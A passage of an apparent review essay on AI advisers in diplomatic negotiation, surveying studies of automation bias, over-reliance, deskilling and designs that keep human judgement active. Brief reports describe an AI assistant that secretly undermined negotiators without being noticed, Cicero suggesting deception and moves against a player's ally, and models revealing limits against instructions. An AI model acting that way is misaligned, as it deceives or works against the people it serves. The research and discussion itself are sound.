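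The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They took the AI's answer 64 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own 65 per cent of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were exercising some judgement, since people who simply deferred would almost never have kept their own answer. But the results differed greatly depending on whether a physician thought the sources supported the AI.

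| What happened | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, AI was right: physician took the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician was right, AI was wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A convincing passage may have persuaded physicians that the wrong answer was right, or physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passage more generously. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the sources at random to settle this. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

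The finding matters for systems such as StateChat that answer from a ministry's own records. The downstream negotiator's adviser might support its figure of 50 units with a real cable in which the upstream minister discusses the river, even though the cable does not show that 50 is the limit. Physicians could at least compare the passage with a question that had a correct answer, but the negotiator would have to infer a secret from the cable.

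Whether the physicians' habits help or harm depends on how accurate the advice is. Alone, they were right 70.8 per cent of the time. They accepted 64.3 per cent of helpful corrections and 35.4 per cent of harmful ones. If these rates stayed the same and the adviser's errors were unrelated to the physicians', an adviser that was right 57 per cent of the time would correct about 10.7 per cent of all answers (0.292 × 0.57 × 0.643) and spoil about 10.8 per cent (0.708 × 0.43 × 0.354). Below roughly that accuracy, advice would do more harm than good. The system in the study was well above it, answering about 86 per cent of similar questions correctly. Nobody knows whether AI estimates of another government's limit are right more or less than 57 per cent of the time.

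### Doctors at work

Wrong AI advice does less damage when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those a pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result. Even if the pathologists had adopted every AI error, only about 2 per cent of readings would have gone wrong.

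Doctors in ordinary clinics may also copy less from AI than experiments suggest. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's content into their notes. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

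Doctors' own accounts are less informative. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German trainee general practitioners said that the decision remained theirs, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Three admitted that an AI answer had once nearly swayed them. The trainees thought the risk was greater for doctors with no colleague nearby to ask. The same could apply to delegates who negotiate alone, as the Gambian official in Bonn did.

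### Good advice that doctors did not use

In other trials, doctors relied on AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. According to the paper, the physicians could have done much better by following the model but mostly did not.

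The same work cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same scans. A delegation could make the second mistake if its AI adviser's output is based on the same cables its diplomats have read.

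More recent results for doctors working with AI are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. They still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

These trials weaken the idea that professionals automatically accept what a fluent model tells them, but they do not show that diplomats should defer more. GPT-4 scored well on cases that had agreed answers. When a diplomat ignores an AI's estimate of a foreign government's limit, nobody can tell whether that is algorithm aversion or good sense without knowing the true limit. As *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, most of this research used written cases rather than advice given during a live conversation.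 Written cases model preparation for talks reasonably well but model the talks themselves poorly.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems older than today's language models. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that this loss appeared in decision-making tasks, while people and AI gained from working together to create content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction.

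*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger successor by the same researchers, includes 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, though only 171 results allowed this comparison. In 2024 the shortfall was 0.23, which is within the new estimate's margin of error, so there is no good evidence that it has grown.

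The shortfall alone does not show over-reliance, because rejecting good advice could also cause it. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people, and better than either alone where people outperformed the AI. People therefore seem to add most when they have information the system lacks. A negotiator often does, since she may have heard the upstream minister's tone of voice or read a classified report that the software has no access to.

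For foreign ministries, the difference between kinds of task may be the most useful result. Combinations of people and AI showed gains in content creation, which would include drafting a cable, and losses in decisions, which would include choosing an offer. Ministries mostly report using AI for retrieval, summaries and drafts, which is closer to content creation than recommending concessions would be. However, *AutoAnalysis* attributes more than 90 per cent of the variation between results to real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so an average from other tasks is a weak predictor for negotiation.

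### Losing the skill

Regular use of AI may also leave people less able to work without it. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera, is one of the few areas where researchers have measured this. AI systems can mark possible growths on the live video. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of several clinics on whether doctors lose skill after working with such systems. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

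A fall of about a fifth would be serious, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. By contrast, Okumura and colleagues found long-term learning and no loss of skill, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on both learning and skill loss as scarce.

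The disagreement may partly reflect how people use the tool. When an AI marks a growth that a doctor missed, she can look again, see it and learn from it immediately, but someone who reads an AI's summary doesn't see what it left out, so she gets no such lesson. Nobody has tested this on diplomats, but by the same reasoning a trainee might learn more from a program that points out a condition she overlooked in her own notes than from one that writes the notes for her.

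Colonoscopy clinics could detect a change because they already counted what their doctors found. Foreign ministries have no comparable count of how often an officer correctly judges another government's position. If officers were getting worse at it, their reports might look the same as before, or better written. A ministry could detect a decline by testing officers on old negotiations where the other government's limits are now known, but only if it had also tested them before they relied on AI.

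## What is known about AI advice in negotiation itself

Unlike the West Point cadets and the doctors, negotiators often face someone with a reason to mislead them about the right answer. Studies of negotiation itself therefore bear more directly on the third premise, that people accept too much bad advice. Most of these studies measure whether people use AI help and how well they then bargain. Very few test whether people follow wrong advice.

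### What humanitarian negotiators asked for

Humanitarian frontline negotiators bargain with governments and armed groups to get aid and protection to people in conflict zones. They are often unarmed while their counterparts have weapons, and they cannot trade away principles such as neutrality. They prepare with templates. An "Island of Agreement" sorts facts and norms into those the parties share and those they dispute. An "Iceberg" traces a party's stated position to its motives and values, and a stakeholder map shows who might influence whom.

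Filling in these templates by hand can take a week or more. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, built three GPT-4 tools that did it in seconds from a case file. They ran the tools 30 times on each of two real, anonymised cases and compared the results by cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are after software converts them to lists of numbers, with 1 as the highest score. On average, different runs scored about 0.98 against each other for the first two templates and about 0.92 for the stakeholder maps. For one case, practitioners had also completed templates, and the AI's versions scored 0.93 and 0.92 against them.

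They concluded that the tools were about as accurate as experienced negotiators, but the scores do not establish this, because two texts about the same dispute will use much the same words. For example, a template recording that the upstream state rejects more than 50 units would probably score very close to one recording that it rejects more than 50 units until the new dam is full. A tool that made the same mistake 30 times would also look perfectly stable.

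The team showed 13 negotiators a video of one tool in use and interviewed them. The negotiators liked the idea of help with long documents and with thinking of alternatives, but worried about confidentiality, Western bias and relying on the software too much. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, had negotiators use AI tools themselves. After interviewing 14 people, they recruited another 18 (15 according to their introduction) for sessions of about an hour. Each participant spent up to 20 minutes using ChatGPT to plan a negotiation based on an anonymised real case, then 20 minutes on another case using an interface the researchers had designed.

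The interface ran on GPT-4o. It filled in the templates, listed the issues and set out a range of outcomes for each one. It marked two limits for each side on that range: the reservation point, labelled the "bottom line", and the red line, which the side's principles forbid it to cross. When the user clicked on an outcome, the interface produced a table of risks, including those to field teams, local communities and the organisation's reputation. It did not recommend an outcome.

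Many participants preferred this to ChatGPT, which told them what to prioritise and what to avoid. One said that negotiators should make such choices themselves, because the right amount of risk depends on how many lives are at stake. Another, who works in Japan, said that advice to seek public support might be sound in the United States or Europe but would fail in Japan because people there do not trust non-profit organisations. ChatGPT also made poor choices, such as giving low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers in a hostage case.

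Responsibility was another reason. A negotiator who follows a manager's instruction can pass some of the blame to the manager, but participants felt that they alone would answer for following ChatGPT. They objected less to a summary from ChatGPT, because reading years of meeting minutes takes time they would rather spend building trust with a counterpart.

The preference for context over recommendations may not fully protect negotiators from automation bias. People tend to over-rely more on a system that recommends a specific action, but the interface that participants liked also estimated the other side's bottom line. In the river negotiation, that estimate would be 50. The downstream negotiator could reject software that recommends a demand and still accept the estimate, which would make 50 the obvious demand. She could edit the estimate, but would need a reason to change it.

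The participants were fairly relaxed about AI errors because they already check information with colleagues and local contacts. Experienced participants worried mainly about novices. But the pilots in the earlier false-alarm experiment also knew they should check, and nearly all shut down a healthy engine. Ma, Mei and colleagues accept that further research must determine whether negotiators avoid over-reliance. Their study could not determine this because nobody scored the plans or planted errors in the software's answers.

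One remark in the interviews suggests how caution might wear off. A negotiator was very worried about confidentiality at first but grew comfortable with ChatGPT because it was so useful. This person now uploads transcripts, though still not security protocols or confidential documents. Nothing in the account suggests that the risk of a leak had fallen.

Practitioners have begun using AI tools before better evidence is available. More than a hundred humanitarian negotiators, from organisations including the Red Cross and the United Nations, tried ChatGPT in a summer programme in 2024. The Bonn sessions for African climate negotiators a year later produced favourable ratings but did not test whether anyone had accepted a mistake from the AI.

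### Advice in the board game Diplomacy

The board game *Diplomacy* lets researchers measure results because players win or lose points. Seven players write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, so they need to win one another's support beforehand. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Meta's Cicero from a player into an adviser.

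Researchers ran 12 games with 41 people, including novices who barely knew the rules. Each turn lasted ten minutes. The researchers randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither. The software updated its suggestions whenever a player sent a message. The table shows how many suggestions players accepted.

| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
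|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players did slightly worse without advice, by about 0.05 points per turn in the statistical model. That is about 1.3 points over the 26 turns an average player took, in a game where a win requires more than half the points on the board. Players did best with both kinds of advice and worse than usual with message advice alone. Novices gained the most. In four of the five games in which they received both kinds, they finished with more territory than they started with, which novices rarely manage against experienced opponents.

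The novices accepted the adviser's moves five times as often as its messages, so they seem to have relied on it for what it did best. Earlier work by Wongkamjan and others had found that Cicero's moves were close to the best possible, but that people were still better at communicating. The novices may also have accepted more moves because they had none of their own in mind, while they could write messages without help.

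Experienced players may have accepted few of Cicero's suggestions because, by their own account, the suggestions often matched what they already planned. Algorithm aversion is another possible explanation, since they were turning down advice from a system that won 8 of the 12 games as a player. The acceptance rate also doesn't count cases where players read a suggestion and used part of it, and many messages that players sent were small variations on the suggested text.

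In one game, the person playing Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked why Italy had attacked, the software suggested feigning ignorance. This advice dealt only with the reply to Russia. The player ignored it, asked Turkey for military support instead, and kept Warsaw.

Diplomats would probably find bad advice harder to spot than these players did. Players can see the whole board and lose points almost immediately after a bad move, but neither is true of diplomats in most talks. Gu and colleagues also did not plant errors in the advice, so the acceptance rates measure how much advice players took, but not how much bad advice they took.

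Cicero also sometimes suggested hostile moves against a player's intended ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that its advice followed its standard of good play rather than the player's intentions. An adviser built to maximise water could cause the same problem for a ministry that would accept 2 units less water for a better relationship with its neighbour.

### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

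Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested three ways of providing the same AI help. In their experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could leave both sides better off. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two decided whether to accept it.

Each group played three games with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acted as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The adviser suggested an offer or reply, which the player could change. The coach commented after the player had drafted an offer or reply. The delegate acted for the player, who could not veto its decision. The researchers scored each group by the share of the maximum joint gain it achieved, and compared the scores with those from an earlier experiment, in which groups without AI averaged 0.537.

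| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Change in the group's score compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The most popular form of help made almost no difference on average, but the margin of error for its effect runs from roughly −0.07 to +0.08, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The delegate's gain was statistically significant on its own but not after the researchers corrected for three comparisons.

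How much people deferred depended on when the advice arrived. Of the players who asked the adviser for a proposal, 71 per cent submitted it unchanged. Only 31 per cent of those using the coach changed their offer after reading its comments. When players had already decided whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept that decision 96 per cent of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. People may defend a position once they have taken it, which would protect them from bad advice but also keep them from using good advice.

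Zhu and colleagues argue that players weakened the AI adviser's good proposals by editing or ignoring them. Accepted offers written with the adviser created about 3.2 points of joint gain, against 2.7 for offers that players in the same games wrote alone. The figures only partly support the argument, because AI-assisted offers were worth nearly the same in the adviser and delegate games. The larger difference was in the offers people wrote themselves, which created more gain in the delegate games. The delegate's offers may have set a better example, or stronger players may have chosen to bargain alone. Zhu and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations.

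*When AI Joins the Table*, an experiment with 120 senior executives, found much larger gains. The executives negotiated the sale of law books between two firms after two and a half hours of training in how to use language models for negotiation. Teams prepared for an hour, some with AI, and then bargained for 35 minutes with one three-minute break in which they could consult it again. A delegation might work in a similar way. When only one side had AI, buyers with AI did 48.2 per cent better than their counterparts, and sellers with AI did 40.6 per cent better. When both sides had it, joint gains were 84.4 per cent higher than without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2 per cent.

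These figures need independent confirmation, because each version of the experiment ran only 15 times. The author also promotes his own AI systems for sales and procurement teams in a podcast episode about the study, AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*. His descriptions of the results also conflict. According to the summary published with the data, the parties shared 28.7 per cent more information when both had AI, but the podcast describes information sharing as lower. This discrepancy matters for diplomacy because negotiators usually achieve joint gains by sharing information and building trust, and the study's most striking claim is that AI makes trust less necessary.

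*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) tested whether an ordinary handbook helps people prepare as well as AI does. Its 267 participants prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off using either a specially built AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT or a static handbook with the same negotiation advice as the coach. The results cast doubt on the assumption that preparing with AI is better.

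Feedback after a negotiation may be more useful than advice before it. The Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* page describes ACE, a coach that looks for mistakes in a user's bargaining and explains them. Its developers built it using transcripts of negotiations between business students. In an experiment with two rounds of bargaining, people who received ACE's feedback did significantly better than those who received no feedback or a different kind. Because they made their own decisions before getting feedback, ACE had less opportunity to decide for them.

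Voo (2026), a master's thesis, comes closest to testing the third premise. In it, 43 people role-played a corporate negotiation in which AI replaced a negotiator, assisted one or secretly undermined one. People advised by the undermining assistant consistently failed to notice the deception, and success was significantly lower in that version of the experiment. The size of the effect is uncertain because so few people were spread over three roles. People who don't suspect deception may still reject a bad suggestion because it looks unwise. Even so, the result fits the river case, in which the negotiator has no reason to doubt her adviser.

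An AI adviser can shift people's decisions towards its own tendencies without anyone intending harm. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people acted as competing sellers, and some could consult a chatbot. A neutral chatbot seemed to lead to lower prices, which is good for customers and bad for sellers. When the researchers had copies of the same model set prices against each other, the copies also charged less than people did. The researchers suggest that this tendency explains the chatbot's effect on the people it advised. Their explanation is tentative and the study was of a market, but a model that tends towards agreement could affect a diplomatic delegation in the same way.

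AI may also change how the other side behaves. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three and labelled some of them as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less, mostly because they received smaller shares in the deals they joined rather than because they were left out of deals. The penalty was about the same when the label described an AI acting on a person's behalf.

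A diplomat with an AI adviser still speaks for herself, so the finding may not apply to her. If it does, she has a reason to hide the adviser from her counterpart. One humanitarian negotiator doubted that governments would be happy to learn that aid organisations used AI to negotiate with them.

### What over-reliance would look like at the table

A negotiator who relies too much on her adviser might adopt its guess about the other side's limit. This would show in a demand that stays at the adviser's figure whatever the counterpart does. If the upstream delegation had argued for days over 46 units and then agreed to 50 after one short break, a negotiator using her own judgement would wonder whether 50 was its limit.

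She might also settle too early. Suppose the downstream negotiator can make one final demand and thinks the upstream limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 60 units. If she demands 48, her chance of success is (60 − 48) / 15, or 80 per cent, and she would gain 3 units over her minimum of 45, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units. If she demands 52.5, her chance falls to 50 per cent but she would gain 7.5 units, for an expected gain of 3.75. The safer demand usually produces a treaty but gives her less water on average. In real talks she can usually try again after a refusal, which makes the bolder demand better still, unless a failure would do serious damage.

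Language models sometimes make safer demands than people do. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study by Ozkes and others in which models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Total gains were similar for the two groups. In another study it summarises, models were more likely than people to reach a deal. A ministry that judged its adviser by the number of agreements reached would count this as a success.

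*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a more extreme version in a simulated sale. The seller would accept as little as 225,000 dollars, and people typically settled around 230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Two of the models drifted to 225,000 whichever side they were on. That price is excellent for a buyer, but a seller who followed such a model would give up all the available gain. Some models playing the seller also revealed their limit early, against instructions. These were small models that newer ones have since replaced, and they were negotiating, not advising. Still, a person who pasted in such a model's draft without reading it closely could have revealed her own limit.

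Over-reliance on AI advice is hardest to measure when it causes negotiators to miss signals in the room. Humanitarian negotiators told Ma, Mei and colleagues that much depends on body language and tone of voice. One recalled drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before the counterpart was ready to discuss anything of substance. Another described how shots fired during talks changed the question of who should provide security. A text-based AI adviser could account for such events only if somebody typed them in, and one participant said he might write down just two points after a phone call.

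Using the software also takes attention. In the chip-trading game, the AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to answer. A diplomat waiting for an answer on her laptop may not see her counterpart glance at a colleague when the dam is mentioned. If she had been relying on her own judgement, she might have noticed and asked about the dam next. Missing the glance would be an omission error, which the chip-trading game could not have detected because the players never saw one another.

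### Whether similar advisers narrow the range of proposals

If both delegations use the same model, or models trained on much the same text, they may receive similar suggestions and so consider fewer ways out of a deadlock. A participant in the humanitarian study feared this.

There is some evidence that different models behave alike. In the simulated sale, every model playing the buyer opened at 225,000 dollars, and *LLM Rationalis?* reports limited diversity in the models' strategies. All the models tested in the CSIS benchmark leaned towards cooperation. But people edit, combine and reject models' suggestions, as the *Diplomacy* players did, so similar models do not necessarily lead to similar proposals.

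The executives' experiment seems to point the other way, since it found 58.5 per cent more development of creative solutions when both sides had AI. But AI could still give each delegation more ideas while leaving fewer different ideas overall. Suppose ten delegations each think of three solutions without AI, and half of the 30 are duplicates, which leaves 15 different ones. With AI, every delegation has the same five solutions. Each delegation then has more solutions than before, but the number of different solutions has fallen by two thirds. Researchers would have to count different proposals across many negotiations to detect this.

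Similar advice to both sides could sometimes help. Two delegations that are both told a joint dam authority is the normal solution may agree on one sooner. Similar advice becomes dangerous if it includes the same mistake, such as the claim that no upstream state has ever guaranteed more than half a river's flow. If both delegations believed this, neither would have a reason to check it. An upstream negotiator with the same model could also ask it what the downstream state is likely to demand, and would then know roughly what advice the downstream negotiator had received before she spoke.

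### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave serving diplomats advice that was sometimes wrong, in real or simulated talks. The humanitarian studies involved working negotiators but did not measure their errors. The bargaining experiments measured results, but their participants were players, executives and online volunteers. The third premise therefore rests on evidence from other professions and a thesis with 43 participants.

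A foreign ministry could begin by testing AI advice in staged talks at its training academy, where researchers can set the limit of what each side will accept. Each diplomat would read a file and write down an estimate of the other side's limit. One group would then negotiate without advice, another would receive an estimate from a supposed desk officer, and a third would receive the same estimate from an AI system. The estimate would sometimes be right, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether diplomats defer more to software than to a colleague.

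The researchers could also include in the file a cable that contradicts the estimate, and record who opens it. They could have the counterpart hint at the condition about the dam, then check whether the diplomat asked about the hint or mentioned it in the report home. These tests would detect omission errors as well as commission errors. The main measure would be the weight of advice, calculated separately for right and wrong estimates.

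The experiment would need about 189 diplomats, 63 in each of three groups, and fewer if each person negotiates several cases. This assumes that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in the weight of advice between two groups, at the 5 per cent significance level, and that individual weights have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The number per group is then 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 / 0.2)², or about 63. A large ministry has enough staff, though releasing them for a day may be harder than paying for the experiment.

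The next step would be to study real negotiations, and *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) offers a model for randomising them. The experiment, registered in February 2026, covers 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Buyers bargain alone, with information from AI, with AI messages that they must send unchanged, or with AI messages that they can edit. Comparing the last two groups measures what human editing adds. The experiment cannot show how much more a buyer could have obtained, because it measures the discount from the advertised price, not from the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

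In real treaty talks, ministries could randomise whether a delegation sees the AI's estimate before or after its members write down their own, though planting wrong estimates would be unethical. Two friendly governments could also each give a neutral third party a sealed envelope stating the worst terms they would accept. After the signing, the third party would open the envelopes and tell the researchers how much more each side could have obtained. This method would work best in minor talks, such as those on fishing quotas or student exchanges, where a leak would do little harm. Each government would also need to trust the other to write down its true limit.

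## Which methods keep the negotiator's own judgement at work

The fourth premise is that having a person make the final decision does not by itself catch an adviser's errors. In Catalan prisons, software called RisCanvi estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes its rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures according to which officials disagree with the software only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials probably do not know how few reoffend, because the software does not display the figure.

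The officials' agreement with the software does not prove that they defer too much, since it may be right about most of the prisoners it rates as low risk. But the officials only confirm or modify a rating already on the screen and never write down their own, so nobody can tell how often they formed one.

Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none. The downstream negotiator could therefore do worse with an AI adviser than without one, even with the right to overrule it. Researchers have tested several ways to help people judge when to overrule an adviser.

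### Writing down an estimate before seeing the advice

The simplest method is for the negotiator to write down her own figure before she consults the adviser. The adviser's number then cannot anchor her first guess, and she has a record of any later change.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether the timing of AI advice affects people's judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three fictional criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. The system was right about the first two cases and contradicted the testimony in the third. About half saw its assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others saw it afterwards. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly among those who saw them before judging.

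That result follows partly from the design, because a wrong assessment cannot mislead people who have not seen it yet. A negotiator also needs to know whether she would keep a sound estimate after seeing the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered first on their own and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected to include many wrong answers.

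When participants' first guesses about a jar clearly differed from the AI's advice, they adopted its number almost completely in 33 per cent of cases and moved more than halfway to it in 61 per cent. Writing down a figure evidently does not ensure that people stick to it. Everyone in the experiment answered alone first, so it did not test whether they would have deferred even more otherwise. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen that suggests they might have. In that experiment, people who predicted defendants' behaviour both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw the estimate first or not at all.

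This method takes very little extra time, since the negotiator has to read the file anyway. But it may make her stubborn, since players in the chip-trading game rarely changed a decision they had already made, whatever the AI coach recommended.

New software could make the method harder to use. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, the diplomat Pérez-Hernández looks forward to AI agents that deliver a tailored briefing at 7 a.m. every working day without being asked. If that briefing contained an estimate of the upstream state's limit, the negotiator would see it before she had formed a view. A ministry could set its agents to send documents unprompted but withhold estimates until the negotiator has recorded her own.

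Earlier AI advice may also influence a negotiator's own estimate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system helped them with the first 60 samples but always mislabelled one type, which made up 10 of the 60. Students who received no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 per cent of those 10 samples. After the researchers disconnected the AI, the same students still misclassified 19 per cent of samples of that type, compared with 3 per cent of equally difficult samples of a type the AI had labelled correctly. A diplomat who has read AI estimates of a neighbouring state's intentions for years may likewise repeat the AI's errors in an estimate she believes is her own.

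### Making users stop and think

Cognitive forcing designs make users think for themselves before or while they see advice. Doctors already use such steps, for example a checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and was wrong.

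Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient.

| | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
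| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly despite wrong AI advice. But people without AI did much better on the same questions, and the forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three kinds of step did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer writing an answer first over a simple delay.

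Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues had found signs of this difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers (both ingredient and substitute) from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoyed such work, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, though the smaller rise could have been chance.

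Diplomats probably enjoy thinking hard more than the average online participant does, which makes forcing steps more promising for them. But in the meal task, the right ingredient was visible in the picture, so a person who paused and looked again could find it. A pause will help the downstream negotiator only if her file contains something that contradicts the adviser, such as the embassy cable about the engineers' plans.

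### Explanations, sources and stated confidence

Explaining an AI's advice may not help the user judge whether it is sound. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that users treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine its content. The doctors who gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI may have done something similar.

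Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a more hopeful account, in which over-reliance results from people roughly weighing effort against benefit, and people check advice when doing so is easy and worthwhile. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports their conclusion that explanations can keep people from accepting wrong suggestions if the explanations make checking easier or more rewarding than trusting. *AI Watchdog* reports that across their five studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

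This suggests that an adviser working from a ministry's records should link its claims to their sources. A link that opens the minister's statement at the right line, with the sentences before and after it, would let the negotiator check the figure of 50 in a minute and see the condition about the dam. Three paragraphs on upstream politics would give her more to read without making the figure easier to check. The extra work falls mainly on the people who build the system, and they can provide such links only for claims that come from documents, not for inferences such as one about a secret limit.

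Another approach is to show how confident the system is. AI-trained doctors did better when they saw ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. This helps only if the stated confidence matches the record, so that advice given with 70 per cent confidence is right about 70 per cent of the time. A ministry can measure that for questions with known answers, but nobody can easily measure it for the secret limits of other governments. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that expressions of confidence raise users' reliance and trust, so a confident tone without such a record does harm.

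Bo and colleagues tried to show uncertainty within the text by colouring the words to which the model had given the lowest probabilities, with strong red for those below roughly 37 per cent. Of the three designs they tested, this had the least effect on reliance, and it lowered users' opinion of the advice. One problem is that the colours reflect the probability of each word, not whether the claim is true. If "50" appears throughout a delegation's file, a model could give "50" a very high probability without having any information about the real limit.

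An easier method is to tell users how often the system fails. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, some students learned beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80 per cent were correct. On the samples that the AI always mislabelled, students told about its errors were wrong 13 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those told about its successes and 29 per cent for those told nothing. Only the difference between 13 and 29 per cent was statistically significant, and only in the later part of the assisted task. In another experiment, people who received a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

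The students who heard nothing followed the AI most, although their later estimate of its error rate, 22 per cent, was the closest of the three groups. People can know that an adviser is sometimes wrong and still be unable to tell when.

### Asking for objections instead of an answer

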